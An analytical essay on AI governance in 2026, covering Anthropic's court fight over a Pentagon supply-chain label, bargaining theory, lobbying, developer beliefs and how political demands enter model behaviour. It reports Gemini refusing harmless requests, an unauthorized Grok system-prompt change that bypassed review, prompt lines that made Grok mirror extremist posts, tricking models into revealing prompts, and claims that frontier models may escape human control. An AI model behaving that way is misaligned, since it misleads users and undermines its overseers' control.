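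Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
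|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why did the department act? | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one before the penalty | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |

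The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict, since a domestic company with a policy disagreement fits "any person" more easily. But the courts also disagreed about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week. The legal question about motive closely resembles the test for a political force, which is whether the government would have done this if Anthropic had refused the term quietly.

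Government lawyers said Anthropic would sabotage Claude, but Lin found that they had not shown this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the quarrel was public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage it.

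The appeals judges gave more weight to uncertainty about the model. They wrote that a recent dispute over whether the restrictions covered an operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. According to Lin's ruling, Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas, one of the judges in the majority, said at the hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". That is true, but in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Unpredictability is a good reason to test any model before using it in a war, but a weaker reason to single out one supplier, and Lin's account of the motive fits the dates better. Neither court doubted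 that the department could have bought from another supplier.

The designation did harm well beyond its legal reach. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After customers had already read Hegseth's post, government lawyers took a much narrower view than he had. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it declined to suspend the designation in April, according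 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin struck down the other designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full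 court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept some ties to the government after refusing. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. Officials were discussing collaboration with the company even as it was being called untrustworthy within the government. A company is freer to refuse when it has something the government can't easily get elsewhere.

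### Negotiators who answer to their own side

Michael's "very close" email came five days after Hegseth posted that the decision was final. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, offers a way to think about such cases. It describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. At one level negotiators bargain with each other, and at the other each must get the deal accepted at home, by a parliament, a party or an interest group. A side's *win-set* is the set of deals that would be accepted at home. An agreement can last only if it lies in both sides' win-sets.

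The same reasoning applies when a government negotiates with an AI company. In a hypothetical example, limits on AI development range from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). The government would accept 0 to 50. The company's executives would accept 20 to 60, since they want some rules that also bind their rivals. The company's key researchers, who could leave and would be hard to replace, insist on at least 40.

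The government and the executives alone could settle anywhere from 20 to 50. Taking the researchers into account narrows the range to 40 to 50, from the highest of the three minimums to the lowest of the maximums. If the government wants as few limits as possible, the researchers have moved the likely result from about 20 to about 40 without taking part in the negotiations.

If an election or a new adviser changes the government's range to 0 to 35, it still overlaps with the executives' range from 20 to 35, and the two sides could sign a deal at 30. But the researchers won't accept less than 40, so the deal would collapse. Putnam called this *involuntary defection*, where a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't. An observer who treated the company as a single actor would see two willing parties sign an agreement and wouldn't understand why it failed.

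A narrow win-set therefore helps a negotiator, unless it is too narrow to allow a deal. An executive can say, "I would accept 25, but my researchers would walk out," and the government may concede more if it believes this. So negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how much their own side constrains them. The government's best reply is to find out what the researchers would actually accept, or to offer them something else they value, such as access for outside evaluators, in return for accepting 35.

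Putnam also noticed that foreign pressure can help a faction at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States, West Germany and Japan each agreed to economic policies that some of their own officials already wanted but could not have passed without outside pressure. A safety-minded executive could use a government's demand for testing in the same way, to overrule a colleague who wants to launch.

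In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth's January order left Michael little room to accept any restriction, and the posts of 27 February left him even less. Anthropic said that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. It is less clear whether its staff would have left if it had conceded. Amodei may have refused to concede because he agreed with the staff, in which case the range of deals they would have accepted made no difference. Lin thought that the government was pursuing two separate courses of action, a quiet negotiation and a public punishment. If she is right, the government was not acting as a single player.

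### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei signed an agreement with the president at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the other signatories were the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder Elon Musk. The signatories promised that each company would put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

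The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but Trump promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

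Companies had little reason to refuse the accord. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already did some of what it called for or had promised to. Its demands were near the low end of what executives would accept, and it required no legislation from the president. Researchers who want stricter limits had no need to block it either, because a voluntary minimum doesn't stop a company from doing more. They would have reason to object only if the accord replaced a stronger law, which is what its critics fear. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

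The accord could still have some effect inside the companies, because an outside auditor's report, like the staff reports that California requires, would reach directors without depending on the chief executive. The effect depends largely on who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can see unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company reads the report. The accord's text was also published, whereas Forlini (2026) had reported in August that the White House planned to share an earlier voluntary scheme for vetting unreleased models with participating companies only.

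### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic the year before. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, reported about $26 million. These totals are small for companies of this size, and they exclude campaign donations and much of the companies' spending on advertising and state lobbying.

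Campaign money has grown much faster. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later cancelled a further donation after OpenAI researchers criticised the group. It favours light national rules and opposes candidates who want strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a rival network that backs candidates who support AI safety laws.

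The two networks fought over a Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety. Leading the Future's attacks made Bores better known, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start, so neither side can show that its spending decided the race.

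Campaign money can influence politicians without changing an election result. A group that can afford to intervene in ten races can worry a hundred candidates if none of them knows which ten it will choose. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates now avoid the subject. If so, spending by both networks may have helped those who prefer no AI law at all. Leicht's evidence is personal knowledge of Washington, and testing the claim would require comparing what candidates said before and after the money arrived.

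### The fight over overriding state law

Congress can *pre-empt* state laws, or override them with a federal law. AI companies have wanted this since states began to regulate them. They argue that fifty sets of rules would be costly to follow and that California should not make policy for the whole country. Opponents reply that states have passed the only binding American laws on frontier AI, so removing them without a replacement would leave none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could do this without Congress, but an executive order cannot repeal state laws.

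House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a compromise in 2026. Their nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act would turn the most ambitious state rules for frontier developers into federal law, and would strengthen and fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development.

Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. One, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked pre-emption and barely mentioned the safety provisions. Leicht, who liked the draft, gives two reasons for the rejection. The groups expected to get a better deal later because of public concern. They had also built their campaign against the 2025 ban with trade unions, child-safety groups and populists from both parties, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for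 rules about frontier models. In Putnam's terms, the allies who helped the safety groups defeat the ban also narrowed the range of bills the groups could accept. Waiting is reasonable if laws get stronger as concern grows, but not if a dangerous model arrives first.

Anthropic ran into similar opposition in October 2026. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Politico had published a confidential bill the company was circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require the evaluators who test models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it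 would rewrite it.

Supporters could call the bill a company's request for regulation, and critics could call it an attempt to avoid stricter regulation. Both may be right, since a bill can be tougher than existing federal law and weaker than its rival. The court requirement matters most in practice, because a government that must prove imminent catastrophe will usually need evidence from inside the company and may not have time to prove its case before a fast release. Anthropic's wish for a judge's approval is understandable, though, since it had just spent seven months fighting a designation that officials imposed before hearing its side.

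### What public opinion has changed

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

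These opinions have changed what politicians say and whom they meet more than they have changed the law. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the White House meeting in September was meant to address Americans' fears, yet it produced only voluntary promises. Congress remains at an impasse, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. Legislators can't tell from a poll answer which bill to support, and people who think AI is moving too fast may still vote based on prices or immigration. Because majorities of both parties agree, neither party gains an obvious advantage by raising the issue.

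The Hugging Face break-in and other hacking incidents might have brought executives to the White House regardless of public opinion. Data centres are better evidence of the public's influence, because local opponents can put pressure on the officials who grant building permits. Trump said at the September meeting that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, to calm opposition from both parties. He warned that data centres might otherwise have to go overseas. The companies made a specific offer where residents could delay projects the companies needed, but voters who worry about human extinction have no comparable way to cause delays.

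## What developers and governments believe about AI, and how belief becomes decision

In the month he signed the White House accord, Dario Amodei also published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. His own company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable models. Building such models while calling for a slowdown follows from a belief about who ought to build AI, though it puzzles many people and some call it dishonest. Other beliefs common in companies and governments lead just as directly to different decisions.

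### The main bodies of belief

Amodei believes that safety comes from leading the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing to build it would be reckless. He proposes building carefully and succeeding commercially so that rivals have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic's founders thought the world would be better off if the people developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

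Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth" (quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and that regulators and pessimists stand in the way. His firm helped fund Leading the Future, the group that opposes strict state AI laws.

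People who see AI as a national rivalry care most about which country leads. In a 2025 order on AI, President Trump declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". This belief combines easily with others. Andreessen's followers can use it to argue against regulation, and Amodei uses a version of it to explain why his company builds AI at all.

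Critics who focus on present harms think talk of the future distracts from surveillance, badly paid labour and biased systems. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models ended her job at Google. The institute wants technology "based on community needs, not on market demands, marketing hype, or technical possibilities". In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object that pursuing machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite".

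In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat AI as a transformative technology that institutions can still govern. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but those drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas many technologists ignore such delays and many defenders of existing institutions are content with them. Two of the three had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that people should compare AI with electricity or the internet rather than picture it as a separate species.

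### Official Chinese views

Chinese officials and party writers disagree about AI too. 红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of articles published in a Communist Party magazine in June, opens with the view that AI is a new "production tool" without independent consciousness. Its author, 杨建磊 (Yang Jianlei), treats panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. On 16 November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

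*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It is weaker evidence of a change in policy. Two writers may disagree, and some readers take the November essay as the journal's own opinion. The essay does not call for slowing AI development. 青原 wants to leave industry room to experiment, attacks unilateral export controls, and suggests that countries begin by cooperating in less sensitive areas such as disaster relief. The claim that no country can manage the danger alone is also convenient for a government that wants those controls lifted.

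The concern is probably more than rhetoric. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks. Around the same time, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) urged American safety advocates to work on making China properly scared. An American official who assumes that China will race no matter what now has to take into account both a party journal that prints the same fears and the Chinese developer Zhipu, which according to jacquesthibs wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

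### From belief to computing power

Beliefs affect AI development well before release decisions, by influencing who founds, funds and joins a company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Investors who shared this concern funded the company, and people in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply. Zarkesh joined in 2024 largely because of the founding premise, and thinks the company selects for altruistic staff. Such selection also affects how much dissent a company's leaders hear.

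Karen Hao's book on OpenAI describes how Amodei's beliefs about safety shaped the company's use of computing power. Around 2019, when he led safety research there, he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. He argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before others caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually, but they lost the argument.

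The argument for building a very large model succeeded for several reasons besides the belief that leading AI development would make it safer. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his idea that larger models would keep improving, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. OpenAI might have built the model without the safety belief, but that belief removed an obstacle, because the person best placed to object on safety grounds was asking for the chips.

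Beliefs also affect which risks people measure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which makes sense if danger grows with scale. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that a threshold like this leaves out economic harm, harm to workers and surprises after release. Kapoor and colleagues criticise tests of whether AI can automate AI research, because most use tasks with answers that are easy to check, on which models have improved rapidly. When they gave AI agents open-ended research instead, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A government that funds only one of these two kinds of test will tend to find support for the belief that led it to choose that kind. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the field's aim, since researchers agree on neither "intelligence" nor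 "generality" and yet organise their work around a machine that has both.

### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Anthropic's strategy rests on an argument that leaders of other AI companies use as well. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Without us, a rival would build equally powerful AI about as soon.
2. We would be more careful with it than that rival, even when care is expensive.
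3. Our taking part does not hurry everyone so much that it cancels the benefit.

If all three are true, the world is safer when the careful company builds. How true they have to be is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Let the risk of catastrophe be *R* = 20% if a rival gets there first and *r* = 10% if the careful company does. The company has a chance *q* = 40% of being first. Let *a* be the chance that rivals build the technology at all without the company, and *s* the factor by which extra competition multiplies everyone's risk. Taking part makes the world safer only if

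*s* × [*qr* + (1 − *q*)*R*] < *aR*.

If rivals are certain to build it (*a* = 1) and competition adds no risk (*s* = 1), taking part cuts the risk from 20% to 16%. But the gain disappears if competition raises everyone's risk by a quarter, or if there was a one-in-five chance that nobody else would have built it. So modest doubts about the premises are enough to reverse the conclusion.

In 2019 it was far from clear that if one company declined to build advanced AI, a rival would build it anyway. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT models depend, but Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research could not persuade executives to pool their resources for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars without saying exactly what it would build and what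 it was for. The claim is much stronger in 2026, because several American and Chinese companies are close behind one another, so one company's withdrawal would delay the others less than in 2019. It became stronger partly because people acted on it when it was still doubtful.

**Is the company more careful?** In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a critic of Anthropic, grants that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. But this compares products, and the argument depends on the company being more careful when caution could lose it the lead. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for caution. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before colleagues would accept a decision that risked falling behind. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) reports that Zarkesh cites changes to Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally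 in certain conditions as an example of competitive pressure.

The premise is also hard for insiders to check, because believing it gives them a reason to think badly of rivals. 杨 reports Zarkesh's view that when OpenAI published data about how its models were learning, people at Anthropic were inclined to see a competitive tactic. If they had accepted that OpenAI was sincerely working on safety, they would have had to ask whether Anthropic's own racing did any good. Every developer can believe it is the careful one, and a company that is right about this may still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

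People may also disagree about what care should achieve. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Someone with that goal could take great care over the welfare of future minds while being reckless with the lives of people today. The effect on decisions depends on how many people with authority over training and release hold this view, and few of them have said publicly whether they do.

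**Does taking part speed up the race?** According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's leaders were at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable. Later they aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually they came to think it desirable to push forward. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Amodei saying on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", and recalls that this confused people when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's progress pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. It may also have helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These are a former employee's inferences, and OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons of their own.

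Defenders reply that a leading company changes how others behave. Amodei expects safety techniques to spread from the leader to its rivals. Even CA23 says that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices, and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. Suppose competition in the invented example raises every risk by a third. Taking part then brings the total to about 21%, which is worse than staying out. If the careful company's influence also cuts the rivals' original risk from 20% to 17%, the total falls to about 19%, slightly better than staying out. So the argument for taking part can hold even if doing so speeds up the race, but only if the company's influence on rivals is fairly large.

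Amodei also replies that extra time was worth less early on. The models of 2023 were too weak to show the faults that matter, he writes, so studying them for longer would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. This is plausible, but it makes the earlier acceleration harmless only if companies can slow down now, and the race they ran has left them with more rivals to worry about.

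The argument also assumes that it matters a great deal who develops advanced AI first. Kapoor and colleagues expect many people to continue to have access to highly capable models. If they are right, a careless developer who catches up a few months later is still dangerous, and hospitals, power grids and other possible targets of AI-enabled attacks need strengthening even if a careful developer is ahead.

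In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on the job of building AI because of reckless rivals has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. He doesn't claim to know whether building it can be right in them. Amodei's plan goes some way towards changing them. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Amodei then wants companies in democracies to agree limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. But he presents coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead, so his belief in national rivalry limits how much he would trade for a deal with China.

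### Shared pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls the visions that guide institutions *sociotechnical imaginaries*. She defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable ..." that people think advances in science and technology can bring about. One executive's forecast would become an imaginary only once many people shared it, ministries wrote it into budgets and plans, and leaders kept repeating it in public.

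Oldenburg and Papyshev used the idea to study stories about AI risk. They compared three manifestos by asking the same four questions of each. The manifestos were Andreessen's, DAIR's statement of its research philosophy, and *The Problem* (2024), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

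| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does AI bring? | Probably human extinction | Growing abundance | Justice, if communities shape or refuse it |
| What is wrong now? | Developers do not take the danger seriously | Regulators and pessimists obstruct builders | Elites and markets direct research |
| What is technology's role? | AI takes over science and outruns people | It solves every material problem | It is political, and not building is sometimes right |
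| Who can change course? | Governments, acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities, organising from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They see similar assumptions in government policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, as if a system's risks stayed the same wherever people used it. They worry that such stories crowd out more modest approaches, such as watching what systems do and adjusting the rules.

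The charge of fatalism is too strong in places. DAIR's writers think inequality will persist unless people organise against it, which leaves the outcome open. One text per group is also a small sample, and similar language in a manifesto and a law does not show that the manifesto influenced the law. Officials may have chosen the 10^26 threshold because they can count operations more easily than they can measure danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

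A study by Bareis and Katzenbach suggests one reason that stories about AI might last. It found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has invested on that basis, its officials need returns and have promises to keep, so they have reasons to go on believing the story.

Ideas about AI can also spread far beyond their origins. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in the 1990s. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. The idea has now appeared in *Qiushi*, although some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The idea could be true despite its origins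 in science fiction, but those origins are a reason to look for evidence.

### Telling conviction from convenience

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt the cynical view that executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to win rules that exclude small competitors. Several company leaders issued the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with nothing to sell, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This makes it unlikely that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't establish that the fear affects what they do.

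rahulxyz points out that companies endorsed "pacing" and then released stronger models within weeks, and concludes that people should ignore whatever they say about risk. But a sincere believer in the "someone less careful" argument would also keep releasing models, to stay ahead. Conviction and commercial interest recommend the same act here, so the act can't tell us which one caused it.

A developer's acts against its own interest are better evidence of what it believes. Anthropic, for example, put billions of dollars in revenue at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. IT之家 reported that in early December 2026 Amodei announced steps to slow the development of Anthropic's next model for safety reasons. Zarkesh, a sharp critic of the company, accepts that delaying the model's early training was a real investment in safety, according to 杨.

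Even these sacrifices are ambiguous evidence of what leaders believe. A company may recover part of its loss by attracting researchers and customers who admire the stand. Its leaders may have expected to lose less than they did, as Anthropic's might have if they thought the Pentagon was bluffing. A delay sacrifices little if the next model was going to be late anyway or if rivals are slowing too, and outsiders seldom know whether either is true. Refusing to make a sacrifice is no clearer as evidence, since a leader may sincerely believe that falling behind would be more dangerous.

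The "someone less careful" argument does, however, imply that a company should stop trying to beat a rival that proves more careful than itself, which would not follow from commercial interest. The company's leaders could say in advance what evidence would persuade them that a rival is more careful. If outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI ran the same tests and published the results, each company would find it harder to assume that the other was the reckless one.

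## How political and ideological demands enter a model's behaviour

A company's or government's beliefs about history, borders or fairness can affect what a model tells people, but only if someone acts on them. There are five main points where people can do this.

### Five points of entry

A government might want chatbots to describe a disputed island as part of its territory. A developer could start by leaving foreign newspapers that reject the claim out of the *training text*, so that the model is seldom trained on the other side's arguments. But the developer would have to train a new model, which would also miss whatever else it could have learned from those newspapers.

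*Post-training* is more direct. Contractors compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, following the company's written instructions. If those instructions favour answers that treat the island as national territory, training rewards the model for giving them. The model may then take the government's side in other disputes too.

A *written behaviour policy* sets out how the model should handle a type of question, for instance that it should describe borders as national law does. It has no effect until staff use it to write training examples, rater instructions or tests. Meta's rules on how chatbots could talk to children were one such policy.

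The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company places before a user's message, usually without showing it to the user. Adding one sentence about the island can change every new conversation within minutes. An *output filter* is a separate program that checks the model's answer and can block it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics. In some cases the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

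| Point of entry | Who usually controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Researchers who collect and filter data | Very little, unless the company publishes the data |
| Post-training | Post-training researchers and the contractors they instruct | A change in answers, or a contrast with the untreated model if the company releases both |
| Behaviour policy | Policy, legal and research staff | The text, if the company publishes it or someone leaks it |
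| System prompt | Product engineers | The text, if the company publishes it or a user tricks the model into revealing it |
| Output filter | Safety and operations staff | A stock refusal, an error message or an answer that vanishes |

Changing the training text takes months and needs many people's cooperation, so someone is likely to question the change, while a single engineer may be able to change a system prompt overnight.

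### Gemini's images and Grok's instructions

Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training pictures, such as doctors who are all white men. Google tuned its Gemini model to show a range of people instead, an aim many people would consider reasonable. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google suspended its generation of all images of people. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the cases that made people worry about how developers adjust their models.

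Google said its tuning to show a range of people had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Beliefs shared inside the company may explain why it wanted varied pictures, but they don't explain the pictures of soldiers. A tester who tried a few historical requests would probably have found the fault.

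xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers people on the social network X, caused three scandals in 2025, and each time the company blamed Grok's instructions. In February it briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and had got round its review process to do so, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

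In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three lines in a statement quoted by Willison. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. This made Grok likely to answer extremist posts in the same style.

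xAI's account of the mechanism is believable, because staff could remove a line and see whether the behaviour stopped. It is less helpful about responsibility. The company did not name whoever changed the prompt in May, or explain why anyone had written the July lines in the first place. Musk complained that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). That might affect Grok's usual answers, but it can't explain a change that happened overnight.

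*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from May, found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it checked that had published their system prompts. Publishing the prompts did not prevent the July scandal. Readers of a published prompt can't check that the software is using it.

### China's tests before release

China tries to control political content before a chatbot reaches the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, discrimination and breaches of copyright. To assess a model, testers need three banks of questions:

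| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

In a sample of 300, the model can therefore answer at most 15 of the questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of those it should answer. Because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, a developer can't pass by blocking everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects without harming the national image, which gives developers a reason to train it in acceptable answers as well as filter its output.

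The standard also requires developers to reject a source of training text if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and to combine any foreign text with domestic text in a reasonable proportion. They must teach raters the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every training example meant to make the model safer. The standard describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for filtering and spot checks.

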